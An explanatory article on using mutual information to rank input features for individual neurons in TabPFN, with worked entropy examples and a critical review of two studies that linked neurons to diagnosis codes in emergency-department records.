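# Using mutual information to list the input features associated with a neuron and a concept

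## Neurons, concepts and mutual information

A mutual-information feature list is a short list of the inputs to a neural network that share the most information with one neuron inside it. Researchers use such lists to describe what the neuron responds to. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model through its internal computations, unlike behavioural work, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Part of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require training an auxiliary model. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) and *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied it to TabPFN, a pretrained transformer that predicts labels for the rows of a table from labelled example rows supplied with them.

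### What it means to interpret a neuron

A network turns its input into a prediction through a series of internal vectors, and a neuron is one coordinate of one of them. When the network processes a sample, such as one patient's row in a hospital table, that coordinate takes a value, called the neuron's activation on the sample and written A. Ten thousand patients give ten thousand activations, so for statistical purposes a neuron is a column of numbers. Knauer and Rodner treat it this way, and their definitions don't use the network's structure.

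An input feature is a column of the data that go into the network, such as heart rate or age. It is written X, or X1, X2 and so on when there are several. Much of the literature, including work by Barez and colleagues, instead uses the word "feature" alone to mean a direction or other geometric structure in the space of activations.

Barez and colleagues use "concept" broadly, for any unit of information that one can recognise as the same thing in different contexts, even if people have no name for it. A feature list needs a narrower kind of concept, a property that a person has defined and that each sample either has or lacks, such as a diagnosis code. The concept indicator B is 1 for samples that have the property and 0 for the rest. A search based on B will therefore miss a neuron that tracks a regularity nobody has labelled, however important that neuron is to the network.

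Two questions about these three kinds of column (activations, input features, concept indicators) are easy to confuse but need different comparisons. Suppose the concept is circulatory disease. To find which neuron tracks the concept, we compare its indicator column B with the activations of every neuron. To find which inputs a neuron tracks, we compare that neuron's activations with every input column. A neuron might separate circulatory patients from other patients very well, while its activation among the circulatory patients rises and falls with age, for reasons that have little to do with the diagnosis. Blood pressure might be closely related to the diagnosis but hardly at all to this neuron's activation.

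Barez and colleagues give an example of a neuron that stands for a concept, a neuron for "blue" in a language model. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and when an experimenter manipulates the activation, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue-related things. Mutual information measures association, so it can provide evidence about when the neuron is active, but an experiment is needed to test whether changing the activation changes the output.

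### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists call a neuron that responds to only one concept, like the one for "blue", a grandmother cell. The name comes from a story Jerry Lettvin made up for his students at MIT around 1969, in which a neurosurgeon cures a patient's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells", then goes on to study grandmother cells. For decades people used the term mostly as a joke, or as a contrast to the view that the brain represents things by patterns across many cells. In 2005, researchers recording from epilepsy patients reported neurons that responded to particular people, including Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry. The recordings didn't establish that these were grandmother cells, because other cells might have responded to the same person, or the same cell might have responded to people whose pictures the patients never saw. The researchers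 took the finding as evidence that few cells respond to each concept, which is a weaker claim than one cell for each.

The idea usually fails in artificial networks too. One neuron often represents several concepts, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A concept is also often spread over many neurons, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 1986 as distributed representation. Knauer and Rodner looked for grandmother cells in TabPFN and found none.

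Some neurons respond to features with no obvious common theme. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites results of Dreyer and colleagues from ResNet50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 in its penultimate layer was highly active for lipstick and for wild boars. Neuron 1506 fired for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The clocks and locks could be grouped as round dials with marks around the edge, but the birds don't fit that description. Language models have similar neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) broke down explanations of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B into small units of meaning, which fell into several well-separated clusters.

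One possible explanation is that the network has too few dimensions for its concepts. A space of N dimensions has only N mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more independent concepts than neurons cannot give each concept its own perpendicular direction. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks instead use directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for this: the concepts must be sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and the network must tolerate some interference between them.

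But a shortage is not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a mere rotation will do it, as a case with two neurons and two concepts makes plain. Let u and v be the strengths of the two concepts in a sample, and let the activations be

A1 = 0.71u + 0.71v

A2 = 0.71u − 0.71v

The network has room for both concepts and loses no information, since adding the activations recovers u and subtracting them recovers v (up to a constant factor). Yet each neuron responds to both concepts. The architecture fixes the axes, while training determines the meaningful directions, and nothing in this small network forces the two to align.

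Some parts of a real network do encourage individual neurons to line up with concepts. Barez and colleagues explain that the hidden layers of a transformer's feed-forward blocks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes the individual axes matter to the computation. The residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, has no such operation, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate there to mean anything. The case for reading neurons one at a time therefore depends on where they are in the network. Anywhere in the network, an interpreter should expect neurons to specialise only partially at best, and a neuron picked for its link with one concept to carry some information about others.

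### Entropy and mutual information

To compare columns of numbers one needs a measure of association, and the measure in question rests on entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If A takes the value a with probability p(a), its entropy is

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over all values of A. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit; natural logarithms give nats, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, suggest thinking of entropy as the average number of yes/no questions that one needs to find out the value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has 0.811 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

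Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about A that remains, on average, once X is known:

H(A|X) = −Σ p(x,a) log₂ p(a|x)

Here p(x,a) is the probability that the two values occur together, p(a|x) is the probability of a among samples where X equals x, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;A) = H(A) − H(A|X)

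A little algebra turns this into an equivalent form,

I(X;A) = Σ p(x,a) log₂ [ p(x,a) / (p(x) p(a)) ]

which compares how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and A had nothing to do with each other.

A small example shows the arithmetic. Let X be a binary input feature, heart rate high or normal, and reduce the neuron to on or off by some threshold on its activation. The probabilities are those that Timme and Lapish use for a pair of linked coins:

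| | Neuron on | Neuron off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate high | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Heart rate normal | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Without the heart rate, the neuron is as uncertain as a fair coin, so H(A) = 1 bit. Among patients with a high heart rate the neuron is on with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 and off with probability 0.2. The entropy of that split is

0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits.

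Patients with a normal heart rate give the same figure with on and off exchanged, so H(A|X) = 0.722 bits, and

I(X;A) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

The other formula gives the same result. If the two variables were independent, every cell would be 0.25. The two cells with 0.4 each contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271, and the two cells with 0.1 each contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132, for a total of 0.278.

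The score can look small even when the link is strong, because mutual information is not proportional to accuracy. Someone who guesses the neuron's state from the heart rate is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% without it, but the heart rate removes only 28% of the uncertainty. If the guesses were right 90% of the time in both groups, the score would be 0.531 bits. It would reach the full bit only if the guesses were always right.

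### Properties that matter for a feature list

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;A) = I(A;X). Knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the heart rate by as much as knowing the heart rate reduces uncertainty about the activation. We know from the network's wiring that the input comes before the activation, since the score doesn't indicate direction.

Mutual information is never negative, though single terms of the sum can be, as they were for the two cells with 0.1. It is zero only when the two variables are independent. This holds for the true probabilities, but a score estimated from a finite sample can be above zero even when the variables are unrelated.

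Mutual information also doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative. If we swap the two columns of the table, so that the neuron is on mostly when the heart rate is normal, the score is still 0.278 bits. Timme and Lapish make the same point about brain cells. If two neurons share 0.05 bits, we can't tell from that whether one excites or inhibits the other.

For discrete variables, H(A|X) cannot be negative, so I(X;A) cannot exceed H(A) or, by symmetry, H(X). For continuous variables, entropy is defined differently and can be negative, which is one reason analysts often sort activations into bins first. The limit matters when comparing different kinds of features. A yes/no feature present in 5% of patients has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so its mutual information with a neuron cannot exceed that, even if the neuron's activation depends only on that feature. Heart rate takes many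 values, so its maximum is much higher. A ranking by raw mutual information therefore compares scores that have different maximums.

The property that most recommends mutual information over simpler measures is its sensitivity to relations of any shape. The usual alternative is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, and which picks up only the straight-line part of a relation. Consider a neuron that responds to abnormal body temperature. Let X be the deviation from normal in degrees, with the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, and let the activation be the square of X, that is 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. Plotted against temperature, the activation forms a U. The average of X is zero, so the covariance is simply the average of the products of X and A:

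(−8 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 8) / 5 = 0

The correlation is exactly zero, although the temperature X completely determines the activation A. Ranking this neuron's inputs by correlation would therefore put temperature last, while ranking them by mutual information would give it the highest possible score. The activation is 4 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.2, so H(A) = 1.522 bits. Knowing X removes all of this uncertainty, so I(X;A) is also 1.522 bits. Timme and Lapish compared the two measures on simulated data with one linear and two nonlinear relations, and found that mutual information detected all three but correlation detected only the linear one.

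A high score shows that X and A are related, but not what the relation looks like. If the activations 4, 1 and 0 are replaced by 3, 7 and 1, the U becomes a zigzag, but the score remains 1.522 bits because the formula depends only on which values go together. Finding out whether the neuron responds to fever, to hypothermia or to both requires plotting the data.

### The procedure in four steps

Put together, these definitions give a procedure that is short enough to state in full.

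1. Choose a neuron and a concept. The researcher measures the association between activations and concept indicators over many neuron–concept pairs, and picks a pair in which the neuron goes strongly with this concept and weakly with the others.
2. Score the input features. For each input feature X, the researcher estimates its mutual information with the activation A. The TabPFN studies did this using only the samples in which the concept was present.
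3. Keep the top few. The researcher ranks the features by score and discards all but the highest; Knauer and Rodner kept three.
4. Describe the neuron. The researcher reads the surviving features together with the concept and proposes, in words, what the neuron may encode.

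## How the procedure was used on TabPFN

To predict which patients will need intensive care, people normally fit a model's parameters to the records of earlier patients. TabPFN doesn't need to be fitted to each new dataset. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe training it once, on around 100 million artificial tables. They generated each table from a random graph of causes and effects, hid some of the labels, and trained the network to fill them in. On a real table, TabPFN predicts the missing labels from the labelled rows in a single pass without changing its parameters, much as a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

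TabPFN receives numbers without column names, and its training tables contained no hospital records, so any information a neuron carries about heart failure has to come from the table it is given. Neuron 49 in layer 8 has the same parameters in every task, but its activation for a given patient can change when the labelled rows change. A finding about a TabPFN neuron is therefore specific to one task and one set of labelled rows.

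### What counts as a neuron

TabPFN represents each cell of the table as a vector, though the default version combines two features of a row into one vector. Each layer updates a cell's vector with information from the other cells in its row, then with information from the same column in other rows, and then applies a small feed-forward network. Unlabelled rows receive information only from labelled rows. In the default version, a patient with 64 features would have 32 feature vectors (preprocessing can add more) and one label vector, which the network uses to compute its prediction.

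Knauer and colleagues took their neurons from the label's vector, which has 192 coordinates in each layer. Knauer and Rodner also used vectors of 192 coordinates but did not state which cell they came from. Their version of TabPFN had 12 layers, giving 12 × 192 = 2,304 neurons. ConceptTracer ran on the successor described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), whose classifier has 24 layers and therefore 4,608 neurons. Because the networks differ, neuron 113 in one study does not correspond to neuron 113 in the other. The layer numbering also differs, since the earlier study counts from 1 and ConceptTracer from 0.

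These vectors are the outputs of whole layers, so they belong to the residual stream, where a single coordinate need not mean anything. The whole vectors are informative, however. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) used them as inputs for classification on 29 datasets. On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, the vectors from layer 12 gave an accuracy of 99.41%, compared with 99.50% for TabPFN itself.

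### Patients, outcomes and diagnosis codes

Both studies used a benchmark from Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning and public electronic health records*. It covers 441,437 adult visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Sixty-four variables are available at triage, before a doctor has examined the patient. They include vital signs, the main complaint, counts of earlier hospital use, and the emergency severity index, which a nurse assigns from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

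There were four outcomes to predict, each a yes/no question:

- hospitalisation, which followed 47% of visits;
- transfer to an intensive care unit (ICU) within 12 hours, 5.6%;
- death in hospital, 0.9%;
- the critical outcome, meaning either death in hospital or ICU transfer, 5.9%.

The concepts were codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), at three levels of detail. For example, R570 is cardiogenic shock, R57 is shock of any kind, and R alone covers signs and symptoms. Knauer and Rodner counted 5,684 concepts at the finest level, 1,239 in the middle and 24 at the top. TabPFN did not receive these codes as inputs, but its 64 input variables include coarse summaries of a patient's ICD codes from previous years. These are flags that Xie and colleagues derived for chronic conditions, such as hypothyroidism or fluid and electrolyte disorders.

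Knauer and Rodner trained TabPFN on a small part of the benchmark. They kept only visits with ICD codes, then removed some visits with the more common outcome. This left 512 training rows for death, 2,712 for ICU transfer, 2,948 for the critical outcome and 10,000 for hospitalisation. At most half of the 512 rows can be deaths, so at most 256 of the 3,295 deaths in the benchmark's training data remained. TabPFN still predicted well, with an AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one) between 0.79 and 0.88 on the test visits, in line with the best baselines of Xie and colleagues. Knauer and Rodner did not use ensembling, which averages predictions over several differently prepared copies of the table.

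Neither paper states whether the activations came from labelled or unlabelled rows, which matters. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) measured how far six tabular networks, including both of these, separate the outcome classes at each layer. In labelled rows, the classes are separated from the start because the label's vector contains the outcome. If the activations came from such rows, a neuron could be associated with a diagnosis only because it encodes the outcome and patients with that diagnosis die more often.

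### From mutual information to surprisal and selectivity

For each concept, Knauer and Rodner ranked all N neurons by their mutual information with the concept indicator, with rank 1 for the highest score, and turned the rank r into a surprisal:

surprisal = −ln(r/N) = ln(N/r)

The fraction r/N is the share of neurons that score at least as high as this one. The top-ranked neuron has the largest possible surprisal, ln(2304) = 7.74, and the bottom-ranked neuron has a surprisal of 0. A surprisal of 6.13 means that N/r is about 460, so r = 5 and the neuron had the fifth-highest score out of 2,304 for that concept.

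Surprisal depends only on rank, not on how strong the association is. Even for a concept that the network ignores completely, some neuron ranks first and, unless there is a tie, has the maximum surprisal of 7.74. Knauer and Rodner report that some pairs reached this maximum, which was bound to happen.

Surprisal is their measure of saliency. For selectivity they divide it by the sum of the neuron's surprisals over all C concepts:

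selectivity = surprisal for this concept / sum of surprisals for all concepts

A selectivity of 1 would mean a perfect grandmother cell, ranked last for every other concept. The best pair found had a surprisal of 6.13 and a selectivity of 0.73. The neuron's surprisals must therefore add up to 6.13/0.73 = 8.4, which leaves about 2.3 for all the other concepts together. If the neuron had ranked at random for them, each would have contributed 1 on average. Instead each contributed about 0.1, which corresponds to a typical rank worse than 2,000th out of 2,304. High selectivity in this sense requires a neuron to be strongly linked to one concept and among the least informative in the network about nearly all the others.

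The two measures can conflict, so the most salient pair need not be the most selective. Knauer and Rodner looked at the Pareto front, the set of pairs that no other pair beats on one measure without losing on the other. To pick the knee point from the front, they rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, added them, and took the pair with the largest sum. If the scale runs from zero to the highest value in the task, the pair just mentioned scores 6.13/7.74 + 0.73/0.73 = 1.79. A neuron ranked first for its concept would have needed a selectivity of 0.58 to match it.

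The search was compared with two versions of sparse probing, which trains simple classifiers to predict a concept from activations. One version fitted a logistic regression on all neurons for each concept and chose the neuron with the largest average contribution, measured by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The other fitted a separate regression on each neuron and chose the one that predicted the concept best. Both gave one neuron per concept, and the search over all pairs scored higher than both. This result was almost guaranteed, because the search had already scored the pairs that the probes chose, and the comparison used surprisal and selectivity, which the search maximises. The comparison does show that a neuron chosen for predicting a concept well often has poor selectivity.

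### The four neurons and their feature lists

Each of the four tasks produced one knee point, and Knauer and Rodner listed three input features for each of the four neurons. Code Q stands for congenital malformations and chromosomal abnormalities, and code V stands for transport accidents.

| Task | Neuron | Layer | Concept | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value | Top three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
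| ICU transfer within 12 hours | 113 | 12 | Q | 6.13 | 0.73 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | ICU admissions in the last year; heart rate; hypothyroidism |
| Hospitalisation | 49 | 8 | V | 5.80 | 0.62 | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | Hospitalisations in the last three months; oxygen saturation; emergency severity index |
| Death in hospital | 78 | 9 | V | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 | Emergency visits in the last month; respiration rate; dementia |
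| Critical outcome | 62 | 1 | V | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 | Emergency visits in the last three months; pain scale; cardiac arrhythmia |

By the same arithmetic, a surprisal of 5.80 is rank 7 and 7.74 is rank 1. Only the pairs for ICU transfer and hospitalisation are statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Knauer and Rodner suggest that death depends on several interacting factors, whereas referral policies largely determine who goes to intensive care or a hospital ward. They interpret one of the lists as suggesting that neuron 49 may encode signs of a chest injury from a transport accident.

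Every list starts with a count of earlier hospital use, followed by something measured at triage. None includes age, although when Xie and colleagues used a random forest to rank predictors of three outcomes, age was the most important for all three. They remarked that earlier hospital use seemed to matter less. These findings are compatible, since a neuron may well track a variable that has little weight in the final prediction. The lists therefore don't show which variables TabPFN's predictions depend on.

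The difference between the results for ICU transfer and critical outcome is more troubling. ICU transfers make up 94% of the critical outcomes (24,607 of 26,174), so the two tasks are nearly the same. Yet the search selected neuron 113, for congenital malformations, with a selectivity of 0.73 for ICU transfer, and a neuron for transport accidents with a selectivity of 0.30 for critical outcome. If neuron 113 had scored similarly in both tasks, the search would easily have selected it in both. The labels differ slightly, and thinning the data may have left different patients in the two training sets, but a neuron that robustly represented congenital malformations should not disappear after so small a change.

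Knauer and Rodner found their four neurons in early, middle and late layers, and suggested that concepts may not have preferred layers. Four neuron-concept pairs out of tens of thousands are weak evidence for this. But later layers do tend to hold more information about the outcome. In *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2*, accuracy on the rl dataset rose from 66.9% with vectors from layer 6 to 86.7% with vectors from layer 12. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that each layer mostly keeps the information from earlier layers and adds to it.

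### Recomputing the p-values

A p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if no neuron had a particular link with any concept. Knauer and Rodner derived it from a formula instead of a simulation. If ranks are random and independent, each surprisal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and a neuron's C surprisals, divided by their sum, are distributed like the pieces of a stick cut at C − 1 random points. The first piece is longer than a fraction s of the stick only if all the cuts fall in the remaining 1 − s, so the p-value for a selectivity of s is (1 − s)^(C−1). The p-value for the surprisal is r/N.

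They took the smaller of the two and multiplied it by the number of tests, a Bonferroni correction, which guards against finding something by sheer searching. With N neurons, C concepts and two measures there are 2NC tests:

p = 2NC × min( r/N, (1 − s)^(C−1) ), capped at 1

The surprisal can never make a pair significant under this formula. Its smallest possible p-value is 1/N, for the top-ranked neuron, and multiplying that by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that significance in effect depends only on selectivity.

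For neuron 113, s is 0.73. With the 24 top-level concepts, (0.27)²³ = 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 2NC = 2 × 2,304 × 24 = 110,592, so p should be 9.2 × 10⁻⁹. The printed value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, more than two hundred times larger. The other rows don't fit 24 concepts either, but one can solve for the number that they do fit:

| Task | Selectivity | Printed p | p with 24 concepts | Number of concepts that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
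| ICU transfer | 0.73 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 20, at the edge of rounding |
| Hospitalisation | 0.62 | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 18 |
| Death in hospital | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.003 | 16 |
| Critical outcome | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | any up to 24 |

Knauer and Rodner don't give the number of concepts per task. Perhaps some of the 24 codes never occurred in the rows they used, although the fitted numbers do not simply follow the size of the training sets. If so, they were right to leave those codes out. A concept that nobody has produces a tie among all the neurons and a surprisal of 0, so it leaves selectivity unchanged, but counting it would raise the exponent and make p too small. The count affects the results, because with 24 concepts and the same selectivity, the pair for death in hospital would have been significant, and the procedure would have succeeded on three of the four tasks instead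 of two.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Diagnoses co-occur, so a neuron that ranks low for one circulatory or metabolic code will probably rank low for related ones. In the extreme case, where a neuron has the same surprisal for all 19 other concepts, the chance of a selectivity of 0.73 or more is 1/(1 + 19 × 0.73/0.27), or about 2%. The formula for independent concepts gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. At 2%, we would expect about 44 of the 2,304 neurons to reach that selectivity by chance. The true probability lies somewhere between these two extremes, but the paper doesn't report enough to determine where. Knauer and Rodner list both this assumption and the dependence between neurons as limitations. Rezaei Balef and colleagues did find that neighbouring layers hold very similar vectors, but a Bonferroni correction remains valid when tests are dependent.

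Rare concepts may have made this problem worse. When few patients have a diagnosis, the estimated mutual information is mostly noise, and so is the ranking of neurons. A neuron that carries little information about anything could then rank near the top for the rare code and near the bottom for the rest, which would give it high selectivity. This would explain why many points on the Pareto fronts, and three of the four knee points, were for transport accidents. It is a conjecture, because the paper doesn't give the number of patients with each code.

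### What ConceptTracer changed

ConceptTracer is an interactive dashboard for browsing neuron–concept pairs across a whole network, a layer, a single neuron or a single concept. Knauer and colleagues also used it to revise the statistics, dropping the ranks and defining saliency as the mutual information itself, normalised between 0 and 1. The top neuron for a concept that the network does not represent now has a saliency near 0 instead of the maximum. Selectivity is still a share of a total, which is now the sum of these saliencies over all concepts.

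A permutation test replaced the formula for p. It shuffles the patients in the table of diagnoses and leaves the activations in place, so each patient's activations are paired with another patient's diagnoses. All of a patient's diagnoses move together, which preserves how diagnoses co-occur. Any association left after the shuffle is due to chance. The shuffle is repeated many times, and the p-value of a pair is the share of shuffles in which the highest score is at least as high as the pair's observed score. Using the highest score accounts for the number of pairs searched. A Bonferroni correction then combines the results for saliency and selectivity. The most serious weakness of the earlier test was its assumption that diagnoses are independent, which the permutation test does not make.

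Xie and colleagues had divided the benchmark by visit, and the patient counts of the two parts add up to almost 31,000 more than the total number of patients, so at least that many patients were in both. Knauer and colleagues removed them from the training data, which left 352 rows for death in hospital, 1,318 for ICU transfer, 1,498 for the critical outcome and 7,512 for hospitalisation. They also dropped every low- or mid-level code with fewer than 100 cases, which cut the low-level codes from 5,684 to 354 and the mid-level codes from 1,239 to 282. They kept all 24 top-level codes. They must have counted the cases in a larger set than the 352 training rows for death in hospital, because 354 codes with 100 cases each would mean about 100 diagnoses per row.

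TabPFN's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85 this time. Fewer than 1% of its 4,608 neurons (at most 46) were significantly salient and selective for some concept. The significant pairs fell into two clusters because selectivity depends on the number of concepts in the set, which has nothing to do with TabPFN. A neuron that divided its saliency equally would have a selectivity of 0.042 for each of 24 top-level codes but 0.003 for each of 354 fine codes, so selectivities are comparable only within one set of concepts.

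The concepts on the Pareto fronts were different from those of the earlier study:

| Task | Concepts on the Pareto front |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Cancers (C); obesity (E66); other disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance (E87); circulatory diseases (I) |
| ICU transfer | Mental and behavioural disorders (F); depressive episode (F32) |
| Critical outcome | F; F32 |
| Hospitalisation | F; F32; heart failure (I50) |

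Transport accidents and congenital malformations no longer appear in the results, although both were still among the 24 top-level codes. The results for ICU transfer and the critical outcome now agree, as they should for nearly identical tasks. Both changes would be expected if noise had shaped the earlier results. But the model, the patients, the score and the test all changed at once, so it's unclear which of them was responsible.

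The sparse probes again missed the most selective pairs, so Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding them requires an exhaustive search. The conclusion holds for this definition of selectivity, under which no other method could have found more selective pairs than an exhaustive search.

### Neurons 162 and 145

Knauer and colleagues discuss two neurons in detail. Both seem to come from the task of predicting death, since their concepts appear on no other task's front. That task has the fewest training rows, and the earlier study found nothing significant for it.

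Neuron 162 in layer 0 responds to code E87, which covers disturbances of sodium, potassium and acid-base balance. Its saliency is 0.12 lower and its selectivity 0.03 lower for E86, which covers dehydration. TabPFN's input has a single flag for fluid and electrolyte disorders that covers both codes, so the paper describes the pattern as consistent with the network distinguishing conditions that the input combines.

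The numbers could have a simpler explanation. The flag itself may be more closely associated with E87 than with E86, for instance because patients who have had electrolyte trouble are more likely to have it again. A neuron that merely copied the flag would then also be more closely associated with E87, without distinguishing between the two codes. The mutual information between the flag and each code would help to test this explanation and requires only the data table, but the paper doesn't report it.

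Neuron 145 in layer 22 responds to code I, diseases of the circulatory system. Among patients with such a disease, cardiac arrhythmia and hypertension were in the top four input features by mutual information with the neuron's activation. Knauer and colleagues don't name the other two features. The earlier study listed three features rather than four. Knauer and colleagues consider the result consistent with the network combining related inputs into a broader concept. This interpretation is natural because arrhythmia and hypertension are both circulatory diseases, but two features can each share information with a neuron without the network combining them. For example, a neuron that responded only to hypertension could produce a similar list if patients with hypertension were more likely to have arrhythmias.

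All the p-values in both papers concern the link between a neuron and a concept, not the feature lists. Neither paper reports the mutual information of a listed feature, tests whether it exceeds chance, or gives the score of the first feature that missed the list. Neither paper reports an intervention on the features, such as changing the recorded heart rate and running TabPFN again to see whether neuron 113's activation changes. Knauer and colleagues do suggest interventions on neurons as future work, which could involve finding neurons related to bias and altering their activations to reduce their influence.

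## Which variables the score compares

The feature lists for neurons such as 49, 113 and 145 involve three variables: an input feature X, the neuron's activation A and the concept indicator B. A researcher can compute the mutual information of X with B, of X with A, or of X with A in only the samples where B is 1. Each calculation ranks the input features, and different calculations can put the same features in opposite orders.

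### Three scores

The feature–concept score, I(X;B), measures how well an input feature separates samples that have the concept from samples that don't. For circulatory disease, a flag for earlier hypertension would probably score well. The formula doesn't include neuron activations, so a researcher could compute the score before training any network, and the list is the same for every neuron paired with circulatory disease. It describes how the diagnosis is associated with the other columns in one hospital's records, and is not evidence of what a particular neuron responds to.

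The feature–activation score, I(X;A), measures how strongly an input feature is associated with the neuron's activation over all samples. The formula leaves out the concept, so two analysts who pair the same neuron with different concepts, such as heart failure and depression, get the same list of features.

The within-concept score, I(X;A | B=1), is the feature–activation score after the researcher has thrown away every sample without the concept:

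I(X;A | B=1) = Σ p(x,a | B=1) log₂ [ p(x,a | B=1) / (p(x | B=1) p(a | B=1)) ]

This score shows which inputs go with higher or lower activation among the positive samples, for example the circulatory patients. It is the only one of the three scores that depends on both the neuron and the concept, but it cannot explain why they are associated. That association comes from a difference between positive and negative samples, and the score leaves out the negative samples.

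### A neuron for which the scores disagree

Let X1 and X2 be two yes/no inputs that behave like independent fair coins, for example a history of heart disease and a high heart rate. Suppose that the concept is present exactly when X1 is, so B = X1, and that the neuron computes

A = X1(1 + X2)

There are four kinds of patient, all equally common:

| X1 | X2 | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
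| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron is off for every patient without the concept. For patients with the concept, its activation is 1 if their heart rate is normal and 2 if it is high.

The feature–concept score is the full 1 bit for X1, because X1 is the same column as B, and 0 bits for X2, because X2 is independent of B.

To compute the feature–activation scores, we need the entropy of the activation A. A is 0 half the time and 1 or 2 a quarter of the time each, so H(A) = 1.5 bits. If X1 is 0, A is certain; otherwise, A is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Knowing X1 therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so I(X1;A) = 1 bit. If we know X2 instead, A is equally likely to be 0 or one other value, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X2;A) = 0.5 bits.

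Among the patients with the concept, X1 is always 1, so it cannot reduce uncertainty about the activation, and its within-concept score is 0. X2 now determines the activation completely and scores 1 bit.

| Score, in bits | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature–concept, I(X;B) | 1 | 0 |
| Feature–activation, I(X;A) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Within-concept, I(X;A given B=1) | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who keeps only the top feature would report X1 under the first two scores and X2 under the third. All three calculations are correct, but X1 determines whether the neuron is active, while X2 determines how strongly. Reading the third list as what the neuron detects would be a mistake, because the neuron stays at zero when a patient has a high heart rate but no history of heart disease.

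### The average over both groups

A fourth quantity, the conditional mutual information I(X;A | B), has almost the same notation as the within-concept score. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures*, a chapter of lecture notes, defines conditional mutual information as an average over the values of the conditioning variable. For a concept that is either present or absent, this means

I(X;A | B) = P(B=1) × I(X;A | B=1) + P(B=0) × I(X;A | B=0)

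In the example, the two groups are the same size. For X2, one group contributes 1 bit and the other 0 bits, so the average is 0.5 bits, compared with a within-concept score of 1 bit.

The difference matters most for rare concepts. Suppose 5% of patients have the diagnosis. Among them, heart rate shares 0.4 bits with the activation and age shares none. Among the other 95%, age shares 0.05 bits and heart rate shares none. The within-concept score ranks heart rate first. The conditional mutual information averages over both groups, which gives 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 bits for heart rate and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 bits for age, so it ranks age first. Passing the whole column B to a conditional mutual information routine returns this average, which for a rare diagnosis mainly describes patients who don't have it.

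The chain rule, which the same lecture notes prove, ties these quantities together:

I(X;B) + I(X;A | B) = I(X;A) + I(X;B | A)

Both sides equal the information that X shares with A and B taken jointly. The left side counts the concept first and then whatever the activation adds, and the right side does it in the other order. Moving one term across gives

I(X;A) = I(X;B) + I(X;A | B) − I(X;B | A)

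A feature can have a high feature–activation score because it separates the positive samples from the negative ones or because it varies with the activation within those groups. The subtracted term is the information X adds about the concept once the activation is known. In the example, the activation fully determines the concept, so this term is zero and the scores are 1 + 0 = 1 for X1 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for X2.

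The chain rule also limits how much the concept can add to a feature–activation score. I(X;A) can exceed I(X;A | B) by at most I(X;B) and, by symmetry, by at most I(A;B), the information that the neuron shares with the concept. Neither bound can exceed the concept's entropy, so a concept present in 5% of patients can add at most 0.286 bits to the score of any input. The rest of the score, I(X;A | B), averages the mutual information among patients with the concept and among those without it, with the second group weighted nineteen times as heavily.

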